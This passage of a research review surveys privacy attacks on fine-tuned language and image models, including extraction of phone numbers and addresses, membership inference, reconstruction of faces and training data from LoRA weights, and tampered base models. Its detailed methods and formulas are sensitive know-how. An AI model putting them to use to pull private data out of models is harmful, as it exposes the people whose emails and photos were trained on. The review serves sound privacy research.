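Szep and colleagues found much less leakage. Their main data set consists of 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They trained models to read a summary and write the plan for the patient's follow-up care. The input summaries contained names, but the researchers masked names in the plans the models learned to write.

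In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B 50 tokens of real text leading up to each name. The untuned and fine-tuned models each completed one name correctly. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name, the untuned model got 25 right, covering 15 different names. The fine-tuned model averaged 46 over five training runs, but these covered only about 14 different names, because fine-tuning had made the model produce the same few names more often. For some larger models, fine-tuning reduced the number of correct completions without the first letter, from 13 to 8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51 to 40 for Gemma-3-12B.

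These results need to be compared with those of the untuned model. On a set of synthetic financial documents, the fine-tuned model completed 11.3% of the personal details that the researchers tested and the untuned model completed 10.0%, so little of the 11.3% can be attributed to fine-tuning. The comparison also undermines one of the researchers' conclusions. They tried prompts that described the attack as a data recovery task and counted every output that matched any name in the hospital data. The fine-tuned model produced 46,186 matches, and the researchers infer that the ordinary true-prefix attack greatly underestimates memorization. But the untuned model, which had never trained on the hospital's records, produced 45,637 matches on the same prompts. Almost all the matches must be common names that any German text might contain.

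The two studies also found different effects of repetition. Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred in the training data explained under 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) about tenfold. The 24% figure comes from a single training run and the looser way of counting matches, so guesses at common names probably blur it somewhat. Still, the relationship is much weaker than in the Enron table, where extraction rose steeply with repetition.

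The difference is probably due mainly to what the models were trained to write. Al Sahili and colleagues trained on emails as running text, so every pass directly increased the probability of the correct digits given the preceding text. The hospital models were trained to write follow-up plans, so a patient's name could affect the weights only if it helped predict the plan, which it rarely does. The training also taught the model to write placeholders where names would go, and the number of placeholders in its output rose from 1,788 to 4,507.

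"Repetition" also means different things in the two studies. Al Sahili and colleagues copied whole samples, so the same words came before the same number every time. In hospital records, a surgeon's name follows different words in each document, so no single prefix becomes a strong cue for it.

One person's archive contains both kinds of repetition. A signature is the same block of text repeated hundreds of times, much like the copied Enron samples. The name of the subject's sister appears in many different sentences, which is closer to the hospital records. The Enron results are the better guide for facts in the emails that Panza's model learns to write.

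An AI double could instead be trained on conversations, with each incoming message as input and the subject's reply as output. The hospital results suggest that the correspondents' secrets would then be fairly safe, at least from this kind of attack, but the subject's would not. The correspondents' secrets can still easily become part of the output the model learns, either because the subject's reply repeats them ("So sorry to hear about the diagnosis") or because the training software treats the whole conversation as text to be learned.

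### Asking about a person by name

The attacks described so far require real training text, which a stranger doesn't have. Furukawa and Oprea tested what an attacker can do with only a name. They took medical and legal questions posted on Reddit and extended each into a longer conversation with an assistant. In the added parts, the user might ask for a draft email to their doctor that includes their date of birth and email address. The users' personal details were all invented, so the base model can't have learned them before fine-tuning. The assistant's replies contained these details, so fine-tuning trained the model to write them. Each invented person appeared in fewer than three conversations on average.

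The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations and used the version from the fifth pass. They prompted it with unfinished sentences of the form "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is" and collected its 50 best answers. Their search method, COVA, keeps many partial answers at once, so it can still find a correct answer whose first token is unlikely.

With only the name, the 50 guesses included the right email address for 15.85% of people in the medical data, about double the untuned model's 7.88%. The untuned model guessed some addresses correctly because people often build their address from their name. Adding a short summary of the person's symptoms raised the fine-tuned model's rate to 20.73%. The attack found only 0.19% of dates of birth from the name alone, and 2.56% when the researchers supplied the real text of the assistant's reply up to the date, with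 other personal details removed.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the Enron experiment. In both cases, the attacker had the true prefix and the model had been trained to write the secret. A date of birth has perhaps 30,000 plausible values, far fewer than a phone number, yet Al Sahili and colleagues recovered at least a third of their phone numbers on the first guess, while Furukawa and Oprea recovered 2.56% of the dates in 50 guesses. The phone-number experiment used a learning rate 40 times higher (though adapters normally need a higher rate than full fine-tuning) and shorter samples. Its phone numbers were also real, so they may have been repeated in the data or seen by the model before fine-tuning. Any of these differences might explain the gap, but no experiment has separated their effects. Invented details test the effect of fine-tuning more cleanly, and the results suggest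 that the Enron figures are too high for a typical secret that appears only once.

Leakage also depended on the model. After fine-tuning, the share of email addresses that the attack found in its first five guesses fell by 0.61 percentage points for a model with 3 billion weights, but rose by 4.78 points for one with 7 billion and by 13.84 points for one with 14 billion. Most people who build an AI double would choose a model at least as large as the 14-billion-weight one, and larger than those in the Enron experiment. The attack also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial model that Google fine-tunes and runs on its own servers. Given only names, it found 5.45% of email addresses before fine-tuning and 13.18% after. The attack needed the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which Google's interface returned.

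A model of one person should be easier to attack in this way. An attacker who wants Todd Vasquez's birthday from the pooled model could instead get the birthday of any of the many other people in the data. With a single-person model, the most likely wrong answers are the birthdays of the subject's family and friends.

One part of COVA would backfire, however. To filter out answers that are merely common, it scores each candidate answer C as

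score(C) = log Pr(C | prompt with the name) − log Pr(C | generic prompt),

where the generic prompt is something like "The date of birth is". In a pooled model, the generic prompt brings out common dates. In a single-person model, it would probably bring out the subject's own date, and the subtraction would cancel the signal that the attacker is looking for. The obvious fix is to subtract the score from the public base model instead, which the attacker can usually download.

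### How some details expose others

A model that doesn't output a person's email address may start to do so after it trains on other people's addresses. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, mainly with GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, and saw similar patterns in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia passages, each address once, after checking that the base model didn't produce them. To simulate an attacker who knew nothing about the data, they prompted the model with 25,000 random ten-token snippets of web text and searched the output for addresses from the training set.

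Researchers saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training and tried to extract addresses from every copy. Some addresses could not be extracted immediately after the model had trained on them but could be extracted later, although the model had not trained on them again. These cases made up as much as a third of the memorization. They were caused by overlapping text. For instance, training on other addresses that contain "john" can make an earlier John's address extractable. The researchers removed the later training text that shared names with 177 such addresses and repeated that part of the training, after which all but ten of the addresses stayed hidden.

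They also trained ten models from scratch on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, with everything else the same. The model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283, about five times as many. Addresses that had been in the data from the start became up to 7.5 times as likely to leak. Apparently, training on more addresses makes a model more likely to write one.

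Removing some details from the training data can expose others. When the researchers deleted every address they had extracted and retrained the model, the same prompts produced new addresses. The original model had given these addresses high probabilities, which suggests that they had already been close to being extracted. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

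Overlap of this kind is normal in one person's archive, where relatives share a surname, colleagues share a domain, and the same first names recur for years. If the subject updates the model every month with new mail, an old address that did not leak in a March test could leak in June because a new colleague has a similar name. An owner who deletes the secrets found by a test should test again after retraining. Both conclusions assume that the effect carries over from addresses scattered through Wikipedia text to real correspondence. That seems likely, but none of these studies tested it.

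### Repetition, passes and the size of the archive

Furukawa and Oprea could not reproduce a consistent effect of repetition on memorization, although work from 2022 and 2023 had suggested that repetition is the main cause. In that earlier work, Carlini and colleagues found that pre-trained models memorize more when the model is larger, the text appears more often and the attacker supplies more context. Lukas and colleagues found the same effect of repetition for personal details in fine-tuned models. Furukawa and Oprea point out that these studies counted up to 100 repetitions and accepted any leaked detail, while the details in their own experiments appeared fewer than ten times and had to match the right person to count as leaked.

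These findings are compatible for a single-person model. A home address that occurs 40 times in the subject's archive is in the range where effects were strong in the earlier studies. If the address occurs only three times, in different sentences, the wording around it may matter more than the count.

It is harder to say how much the number of training passes matters, because the studies differ in so many other ways.

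| Study | Training data | Passes | Recovered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Sahili and colleagues | 14,500 email samples | 3 | 33.5% and 44.8% of phone numbers with one copy |
| Wang and Asokan | 10,000 emails | 5 | 28.9% and 35.8% of phone numbers, given the text on both sides |
| Furukawa and Oprea | Medical conversations of invented users | 5 | 15.9% of email addresses in 50 guesses (7.9% untuned) |
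| Szep and colleagues | 26,306 hospital summaries | 10 to 25 | One name (also one untuned) |
| Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa* | Customer-support messages with 200 passwords | 200 | 37 passwords |

The password experiment shows that the number of training passes is, by itself, a poor guide to how much can be recovered from a model. Marinelli and Eckhoff took the first 200 passwords from RockYou, a well-known list of leaked passwords, and inserted them into customer-support messages in the form "My credential is [password]". They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B with LoRA for 200 passes, deliberately far too many, to make the passwords easier to retrieve, and recovered 37 of the 200.

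That is weak evidence about an email assistant that trains for three to seven passes. The list also begins with common passwords such as 1234567890, and a fair count would subtract those that the model could guess before fine-tuning. But the experiment also understates the danger, because all 200 passwords followed the same three words, so each was only one of 200 possible completions of a single prompt. If a person had once emailed a colleague one password, a model fine-tuned on their email would not have learned 199 alternatives to it.

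The copied samples in the Enron experiment give a rough indication of how additional training passes might affect recovery. Over three passes, the model trained six times on each sample that appeared twice. Panza's adapters are trained for five or seven passes, so a phone number in a single email would be repeated about as often as a sample in the two-copy group, where the attack recovered 37.6% and 60.8%. The comparison is imperfect because additional passes also repeat all the other emails.

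The effect of archive size is also unclear. According to the capacity argument, a small archive is easier to memorize in full because the adapter has spare capacity. Borkar and colleagues found that adding more addresses increased the leakage per address, which suggests the opposite, but they varied only the number of addresses and kept the surrounding text the same. None of these studies compared the leakage from a model trained on 200 emails with that from a model trained on 2,000 emails from the same source.

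Savine ran the experiment closest in size to a personal archive, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on about 2,900 sentences (some 70,000 words) from medical case reports. After three passes, a membership inference test that compared each sentence's probability under the fine-tuned and base models had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.83 with very small adapters of rank 1 to 4. Even a small adapter trained on a small data set therefore retains evidence of which sentences it was trained on. The AUROC rose with the rank up to about 50 and then levelled off. Szep and colleagues found something similar for names. An adapter of rank 64 leaked no more names in total, counting repeats, than one of rank 8, but it leaked 23 different names instead of 17.

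### How much real text the attacker needs

A prefix helps most when it runs right up to the secret. When Wang and Asokan gave LLaDA-8B the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage with an email address somewhere in the rest, it recovered 1.95% of the addresses. When they gave it all the text up to the address, it recovered 16.3%. A client who knows only the opening of the subject's standard quotation is therefore much less likely to extract the price than one who knows every word before it.

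The text after a secret also helps recover it. With Llama-2-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, prompting with the full prefix recovered 35.9% of addresses. The researchers then generated 16 candidates for each address, appended the real text that followed it, and kept the candidate that made the whole passage most probable, which added 14 percentage points. People often have such text without the secret, for example when a court releases emails with the phone numbers blacked out.

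Longer prefixes also help a model guess text it has not memorized. In the synthetic financial documents of Szep and colleagues, even the untuned model did better with longer prefixes, up to 100 tokens. A fine-tuned model's improvement with longer prefixes is therefore evidence of memorization only to the extent that it exceeds the untuned model's improvement.

The setting that controls randomness in the output can matter as much as the prompt. In one example from Savine, the training data contained a sentence 16 times. Given the first half of the sentence, the model completed it perfectly when there was almost no randomness. At the higher settings common in chat systems, only six tokens in a row matched, and the rest was plausible text on the same subject. Most of these experiments took the model's most probable answer, so a public AI double may leak less per question than they suggest, though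 this protection is limited because a visitor can ask again.

### The missing test on one author's emails

None of these experiments extracted secrets from a model trained on one author's text. Even the Enron studies used mail from many employees. Theory suggests that a model trained on one person's text leaks more than one trained on many people's text, but this is still an inference.

The test would not be hard to run. Twenty volunteers could each fine-tune a model on their own sent mail with a recipe like Panza's. Before training, a script would plant 50 random six-digit codes in each archive, in sentences such as "The code for the side door is 447120." Random codes avoid the baseline problem in the Enron results because the base model can't have seen them, they occur nowhere else, and a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

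The script would vary how the codes appear. Some would occur once and others four or 16 times, either in an identical sentence or in new wording each time. Half would be in the subject's own sentences and half in messages the subject quotes from someone else. Training would cover archives of 150, 750 and 3,000 emails, with three, five and seven passes, to separate the effect of archive size from that of the number of passes.

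The most important comparison is with a pooled model trained on the same number of emails, drawn equally from all 20 volunteers, with the same number of codes and the same training procedure. Any difference in leakage would be due to the number of authors. Testing for leaks of real facts, such as a volunteer's address, would also require a second model for each volunteer, trained on the same archive with the address replaced by an invented one. If both models produce the real address equally often, the first one didn't learn it from the emails that stated it.

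Experimenters should test each model against three kinds of attacker. A stranger asks for the side-door code in the chat window. A colleague types in the real email up to the code. A thief places the same text at the start of the model's reply and reads the probabilities of what comes next. In the thief's test, the experimenters can compare the probability of the true code with those of 1,000 random codes. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/1,001 by Cooper and colleagues' formula, far lower than a few dozen held-out emails allow.

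With 1,000 codes, a leak rate of 10% would have a sampling error of about one percentage point if the codes were independent. Codes in the same person's model are not fully independent, so the true error would be larger, and recruiting more volunteers would reduce it more than planting extra codes in each model would. The results of the stranger's plain questions would matter most to anyone planning a public AI double. If those questions recover nearly as many codes as the thief's prompts do, keeping the weights secret protects very little, but if they recover almost none, the main danger is theft of the adapter.

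## Experiments that start from the model's weights

Someone who copies the adapter can work out what the model learned from the subject and what the base model already knew. A visitor to a chat window can't do this reliably, because they see only the fine-tuned model's text, which mixes the two. The base model is public, so the person with the adapter can run the model on the same input with and without it. Any difference in the output comes from fine-tuning, which for a single-person model means the subject's data, apart from some randomness in the training.

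The thief can also examine the weight changes, the product BA in each adapted layer. Researchers have used such changes to reconstruct a face and training images, check whether a text was in the training data, and recover facts that a model had stopped giving. The results for images are much stronger than those for text.

### Redrawing a face from an adapter

*Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (Yao, 2024) is the closest test of a single-person model. Yao trained each adapter in the main experiment on about three to six photographs of one person's face. The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt, to produce an image.

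People who fine-tune such a model usually pair the photographs with a trigger word, a made-up string such as "xxxabc". The fine-tuned model draws the person if the prompt contains the trigger word and an ordinary face if it doesn't. An owner might share the adapter but keep the trigger word secret, like a password. Yao tested whether this secrecy protects the person, using an attacker who had the adapter and the public base model but no photographs, prompts or trigger word.

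Before an image model uses a prompt, it converts the words into numbers, called an embedding. Yao trained a second network, an encoder, that takes an adapter's weights and produces an embedding to use instead of the prompt's. Training the encoder requires photographs of many other people. For each of them, the attacker fine-tunes an adapter, gives its weights to the encoder, and puts the resulting embedding into the fine-tuned model. The attacker then measures how well the model removes noise from photographs of that person and adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors. The encoder also works on adapters for people who were not in its training data.

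Yao trained the encoder on 5,000 people from CelebAHQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, and tested it on others. A face recognition program identified the right person in the redrawn images with an accuracy of 0.99, the same as for images that the model drew with the real trigger word. Two older methods start from a random input, simulate the fine-tuning, and change the input until the simulated weight change matches the real one. They scored 0.010 and 0.013, and at most 0.031 when Yao varied their settings. Yao attributes their failure to the many random elements in fine-tuning an image model, which make the process hard to retrace.

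The encoder uses only the weights, but the fine-tuned model generates the face. The attack therefore finds another way to make the model generate what its owner trained it to produce. This shows that a secret trigger word gives no protection once someone has the adapter.

The attack produced new pictures of the person's face but did not recover the original photographs or the pose, room and companions they showed. If the subject's identity is already public, this gives the attacker little that isn't already online, except a convenient way to make fake pictures. The risk is greater for a private person who shares an adapter without a name on it, because the attacker could run the generated face through a face search engine to try to identify them.

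Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and an attacker has to train a new encoder for each different base model. Yao trained one for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and got an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.98 with the trigger word. Yao did not test much newer image models, but the attack exploits the adapter's ability to draw the subject, and an adapter for a better model presumably draws it better.

### Continuing in the direction of fine-tuning

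Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, tried to recover the training images. Fine-tuning shifts a model's output part of the way from what it generated before towards the new training images. Their method, FineXtract, extends this shift past the point where training stopped.

Let p_base(x) and p_tuned(x) be the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model generate an image x, and let q(x) be the distribution of the training images alone. Wu and colleagues assume that

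p_tuned(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ,

where λ runs from 0, for a model that has learned nothing new, to 1, for a model that generates only its training data. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a weighted average of log p_base and log q. The attacker has both models but not q, so they solve for it. With w = 1/λ, and leaving out a constant,

log q = log p_tuned + (w − 1)(log p_tuned − log p_base).

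An image model doesn't output these probabilities, but the noise it predicts at each step indicates which changes to the picture would make it more probable. The attacker therefore runs both models at every step and combines their noise predictions, written ε, in the same way:

ε_q = ε_tuned + (w − 1)(ε_tuned − ε_base).

Suppose fine-tuning went a third of the way, so that w is 3. If the base model predicts a noise value of 10 for some pixel and the fine-tuned model predicts 12, the attacker uses 12 + 2 × 2 = 16. The attacker doesn't know λ, so they have to try several values of w. If w is too high, the pictures become unrealistic.

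Any single picture made this way could still be invented rather than memorized, so FineXtract generates 50 pictures for every training image and groups similar ones. Memorized images tend to reappear from different random starts, while invented ones vary more. The attacker takes the most typical picture in each group as a guess at one training image.

Wu and colleagues scored the guesses with software that detects copied images and rates similarity from 0 to 1. They counted a training image as extracted if a guess scored above 0.6 under a loose threshold or 0.7 under a strict one.

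| Training images | All weights fine-tuned: loose | All weights fine-tuned: strict | Adapter: loose | Adapter: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 paintings by one artist | 22% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 to 6 photographs of one object | 45% | 25% | 18% | 4% |
| The sets behind ten models published online | 38% | 13% | 11% | 2% |

Wu and colleagues say they extracted about 20% of the images in most cases. That is fair for the loose counts, but the strict counts are much lower. Adapters leaked far less than models in which every weight could change. The main experiments used paintings and objects rather than people.

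The base model contributed a lot to these results. When the researchers used only the fine-tuned model and kept the grouping step the same, the loose rate for adapters trained on objects fell from 18% to 5%.

The attacker in the table also knew the caption the owner used in training. In a smaller test on four artists, with all weights fine-tuned, the loose rate was 35% with the caption and zero without it. But an attacker can recover part of the caption from the weights. The first layers that fine-tuning changes take the caption's embedding as input, so their weights change mostly along the directions of that embedding. The researchers searched for words that fit those directions and, for the caption "art style of Post Impressionism vincent", recovered "attributed impressionism vincent". Three-word captions of this kind brought the extraction rate back up to 15%.

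Some experiments compare models trained on one subject with models trained on several, which studies of text have not done. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on five photographs of an object and five paintings. They extracted 18% of the images by the loose count, compared with 55% when each kind of image had its own model. This fits the prediction that a model of one subject leaks more, but the combined model also learned its subjects less well. Mixing artists did not have the same effect, as the rate was 22% for one artist, 20% for two and 23% for five. Wu and colleagues conclude that more styles make extraction harder, but they base this on a fall in average similarity from 0.449 to 0.388, not on the number of images extracted.

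### The size and kind of the training data

FineXtract sorts its pictures into as many groups as there were training images, so the attacker needs to know that number. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can work it out from the adapter's weights. With the same training recipe, fewer images led to larger weight changes, probably because a model overfits a small set faster.

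To estimate how many images an adapter was trained on, Salama and colleagues computed the singular values of BA in each layer, which measure how strongly BA scales its input along each of its main directions. For each layer, they found the closest match among adapters with known training sets and counted the size of that adapter's set as one vote. For sets of one to six images, the estimate was exactly right 69% of the time and off by 0.36 images on average. Always guessing three would give an average error of 1.5. The method also distinguished among sets of 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images with 92% accuracy.

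All of these were image models. The size of an email archive is rarely secret, so the same result for text would mainly help attackers carry out other attacks.

A text adapter can also reveal the kind of data it was trained on, although access to the weights may not help. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small language model on 18 public data sets from five fields: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. A classifier then predicted each adapter's field without having trained on any adapter from the same data set. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

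| What the classifier used | Correct field | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to 200 neutral prompts | 64% | 42% to 86% |
| The model's internal activity on those prompts | 61% | 42% to 81% |
| Summary statistics of the weights | 42% | 19% to 64% |

The interval for the weights includes chance, so this experiment doesn't show that the weights reveal the field. Asking the model about its morning routine and similar topics worked at least as well. Rane suspects the statistics left out too much because they recorded the size of each weight change but not its direction. For images, *W2T* (2026) reports some success predicting facial features in the training photographs from the adapter's weights alone.

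Rane also trained a third adapter for each of the 18 data sets, using newly drawn examples, and tested whether the classifier could identify which data set each adapter came from. It was right every time using the weight statistics and 98% of the time using the answers. If this carried over to people, removing the name from an adapter would not make it anonymous. Someone could train adapters on the public writing of several suspects and see which one the unnamed adapter resembled most. But a set of Python exercises and a set of poems differ far more than two colleagues' emails do. The weight statistics also depend on the training recipe. When Rane raised the rank from 16 to 64, the classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical.

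### Checking whether a text was in the training data

An attacker who already has a text, such as a leaked letter, can use the two models to judge whether the subject's archive contained it. Let L(x) be a model's loss on a text x, the average of −log p over its tokens, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The simplest comparison is

score(x) = L_base(x) − L_tuned(x).

Suppose the base model has a loss of 1.5 on a routine meeting reminder and 3.0 on a letter to a lawyer, and the fine-tuned model has losses of 1.4 and 2.2. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by only 0.1 on the reminder but by 0.8 on the letter, so the letter is more likely to have been in the training data, even though the fine-tuned model has a lower loss on the reminder.

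Ran, He and colleagues (2025) measured in *LoRA-Leak* how much the base model helps identify training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and two smaller models with adapters on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, making three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 items from each dataset. They tried to tell 512 training items from 512 others with fifteen scoring methods. The best method for Llama-2 uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, and adjusts each for the model's uncertainty at that point.

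| AUROC for Llama-2, best method | Fine-tuned model only | With the base model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |

Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the phone numbers, an attacker who accepts false alarms on 5% of other texts would detect about 28% of the medical training items with the base model and 17% without it. The attacker would still be far from certain about any one letter. But the score rose with further training, and after ten passes the best methods' scores approached 1.0, especially on Llama-2.

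Panza's five or seven passes fall between these two cases. Its archives are also much smaller than the sets Ran and colleagues used, which should make overfitting worse and detection easier. Adapters that changed only the attention matrices leaked less, scoring 0.597 on the news articles against 0.765 for adapters on all matrices. Attention adapters also stored less in the capacity measurements.

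Subtracting the base model's loss removes the effect of what the base model had already learned, but not of the subject's style. A positive score is therefore no evidence by itself, and the attacker still needs other letters by the subject for comparison.

### Bringing back what a model has stopped giving

Someone who has the weights can also train the model further. An attack called Janus recovered personal details from a model by fine-tuning it on genuine examples, such as the real email addresses of some of the people in its training data. In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues later studied whether an attacker could do this without genuine examples.

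In their main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Medium, an old and small model, on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive. They then trained it on Wikipedia text, which made it worse at recalling the addresses, though it still gave the right address for 42 of 100 test names. The attacker collected several guesses from this model for each name and kept the 50 guesses to which the model assigned the highest probability, without knowing which were right. After training a new adapter on these guesses, the attacker recovered 63 of the 100 addresses. With 50 genuine pairs, as in Janus, the attacker would have recovered about 66.

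To test whether the attack recovered memorized addresses or only improved the model's guesses, the researchers applied the same adapters to a second model, trained the same way but without the 100 test pairs. The second model got 13 addresses right both before and after the attack, so the first model's gain depended on having learned the addresses earlier.

A model can recover facts by training on its own guesses, probably because the training restores its ability to match names to addresses, which the Wikipedia text had weakened, and adds little information about any particular person. In two variations of the experiment, shuffling the names in the requests made no difference, but replacing them with a generic request removed the whole gain. The attack also still reached 57% when the names in its training examples belonged to nobody in the data and none of the test addresses appeared among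 the guesses.

The effect varied across the six models that Li and colleagues tested, from 6 to 21 additional addresses per hundred, and it has clear limits:

- **Random pairings.** The researchers had derived each name from the address itself, so "Alice Smith" went with an address beginning "alice.smith". When they paired names with random strings instead, the model recalled 1% before the attack and 1% after it. In an earlier version of that experiment, the model had known 95% of the random addresses before its training on Wikipedia.
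- **Addresses outside the company.** Also in an earlier version, the attack barely helped once the researchers left out all addresses at Enron's own domain. Recovery went from 46% to 47%.
- **Unlearning.** Some training methods deliberately make a model less likely to give specific answers. After one such method, recovery went from 71.0% to 71.3% in a mild version and stayed at 32.0% in a strong one.

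If an adapter trained on one person's data stops giving an old address after a few months of training on newer mail, the address may still be recoverable. The evidence doesn't extend to door codes and passwords, which resemble the random pairings that this attack failed to recover, but they may also remain in the weights.

### From faces to emails

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest counterpart to Yao's experiment for text, an attempt to recover a skill document from the adapter it was converted into. Skill documents are written instructions that teach an AI agent how to do a kind of task. Developers sometimes convert them into adapters to keep prompts short.

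Networks that took only the weights as input could identify which document an adapter belonged to. One network picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. Writing out the document's contents was harder, and the best weights-only method recovered about 22% of the key instructions. The researchers then attached the adapter to its base model and added a small second adapter, trained on thousands of other documents to make such a model write out what it had stored. This recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions. With a different document's adapter in place of the original, the rate fell to between 1.3% and 1.5%, so the recovered text did come from the adapter. As in Yao's attack, running the fine-tuned model worked much better than analyzing its weights without running it.

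How an adapter had learned its document mattered even more. The method recovered 90% to 93% of the prose at the highest rank from adapters trained to recite a document word for word. When adapters were trained only to behave as the document instructed, it recovered 1% to 2%, less than it did with the wrong adapter attached.

Panza's adapters are closer to the reciting kind, because they learn to write the subject's emails. But the reciting adapters were trained until they reproduced a single document perfectly, while Panza makes a few passes over hundreds of emails. The recovery rate for an email archive could therefore be anywhere between these extremes. The thief would also have to deal with invented statements. In the experiment that recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions, 39% of the statements in the recovered documents had no support in the originals.

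Swadha and colleagues used another approach that revealed information even from adapters that had learned only behaviour. They had an AI agent run the base model and the adapted model on the same tasks and describe how the two models differed. Two of the adapters contained an arbitrary habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move in a text game. The agent described the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions. A thief might learn a subject's unstated habits in the same way, such as always giving a discount when a client asks twice.

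Simpler comparisons produce lists of words. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, and ranks the tokens that fine-tuning promoted. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a similar method that uses the models' internal activity on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For an email adapter, such a list would probably include the names of the subject's family and employer, but would not show how they are connected.

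The formula behind FineXtract also works for text, and Swadha and colleagues used a version of it to exaggerate an adapter's answers. For example, a base model might give every four-digit door code a probability of 0.01%. If fine-tuning makes the true code 23 times as probable, which was the average increase for planted identifiers that appeared once, its probability rises to 0.23%. Extrapolating by the same amount again raises it to about 5%, and extrapolating by twice that amount raises it to about 55%. These figures assume that fine-tuning leaves all the other codes equally probable. In practice, it would also make some wrong codes more probable by accident, and the extrapolation would exaggerate those increases too. It is unknown how often the true code would be the most probable.

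Yao's success also depended on repetition, which most secrets in an email archive lack. Every training photograph showed the same face, so the adapter learned the face from all of them, and one new picture is enough to reveal it. The counterpart in an email archive is the subject's writing style, which a thief gets by running the model. A door code mentioned once is more like a detail that appears in only one photograph, such as a painting on the wall. For such details, the best guide from image models is FineXtract's strict rate for adapters, which was between 1% and 4%.

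None of these experiments used an adapter trained on one person's correspondence, although the Enron archive could be used for such a test. Researchers could train one adapter per employee, use most of these to train a separate adapter to write out their contents, and test it on the rest. Repeating the test with a different employee's adapter attached would show how much of the recovered text was specific to the person and how much would have appeared for any Enron employee.

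## Experiments with tampered base models and adapters

Anyone can publish a base model on the popular hosting sites. A supplier who tampers with a model before releasing it can influence how much of the subject's data it memorizes, or how easily it reproduces that data, once the subject trains it on their emails.

The supplier still needs access to the finished model or the training process to collect the data, but an attacker who only wants the model to misbehave needs neither. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model mishandle private information even if nobody has tampered with anything.

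### Base models that memorize more

*PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who trains a reputable model on text similar to the victim's and publishes the result as an ordinary base model. Because this model has already learned the general style of such text, the victim's fine-tuning stores more about individual texts in the same number of passes. A second version is meant for victims who stop training when the model reaches a certain quality. This version starts out worse, so the victim trains for longer and repeats each text more often.

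For their email experiment, the researchers divided the Enron archive into three parts: one for the victim, one for the attacker and one for comparison. The victim fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 117 million weights, using rank-16 adapters and 20 passes over the data. The attacker could submit any text to the fine-tuned model and see the model's loss on it.

| Enron emails, GPT-2 with adapters | Untampered base model | Tampered base model |
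|---|---|---|
| AUROC for membership inference | 0.760 | 0.938 |
| Training emails detected with 1% false alarms | 3.1% | 17.4% |
| Perplexity on new emails | 20.1 | 17.1 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the tampered model's lower perplexity means it was better at email. A user who tried both models would prefer it.

Twenty passes is far more than Panza's five or seven. But tampering still raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.872 in a test that used GPT-2 Large, five passes and an older type of adapter.

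Almost all the benefit of tampering goes to whoever made the model. These scores rely on comparison with a second model that the attacker trained on their own similar text. In a related test without this second model, tampering raised the AUROC only from 0.550 to 0.553, so an ordinary visitor would gain almost nothing. The attacker's emails also came from the same company as the victim's. A supplier who doesn't know who will download the model would have to prepare it with emails from unrelated people, which would probably work less well.

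Liu and colleagues also simulated a careful user who inspects the base model before training. Given the beginnings of the user's texts, the tampered model reproduced the next few words for 4.9% of them, compared with 3.6% for the untampered model. To notice such a small difference, a user would need a trusted copy of the original, which they could simply use instead.

In another experiment, the attacker tampered with the base model using a redacted copy of the victim's emails, with phone numbers and email addresses masked. The victim then fine-tuned the model on the original emails using differential privacy with a very strict privacy budget of 0.05. Three email addresses passed the researchers' threshold for reliable extraction, compared with no secrets when the victim started from an untampered model.

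The guarantee may still have held. It protects a fact less the more samples contain it, and these three addresses may have occurred in many. The attacker's model might also have inferred them from names that the redaction left in place. Either way, if someone publishes redacted emails and later trains a model on the full versions, an attacker may be able to recover the masked details from that model.

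### Base models prepared for particular texts

*Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used unlearning, a technique normally used to suppress specific answers, as an attack. The attacker makes a model unlearn distorted versions of texts that the victim is likely to train it on. Training on distorted copies is a common way to prevent overfitting. The researchers found that unlearning them has the opposite effect, so the model overfits the real texts more when the victim later fine-tunes on them.

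Before releasing the model, the attacker must have the targeted texts, or at least the openings needed to extract the rest. A former colleague of the subject has these, unlike the supplier of a popular model used by strangers, and could recommend the model to the subject as a "good model for email."

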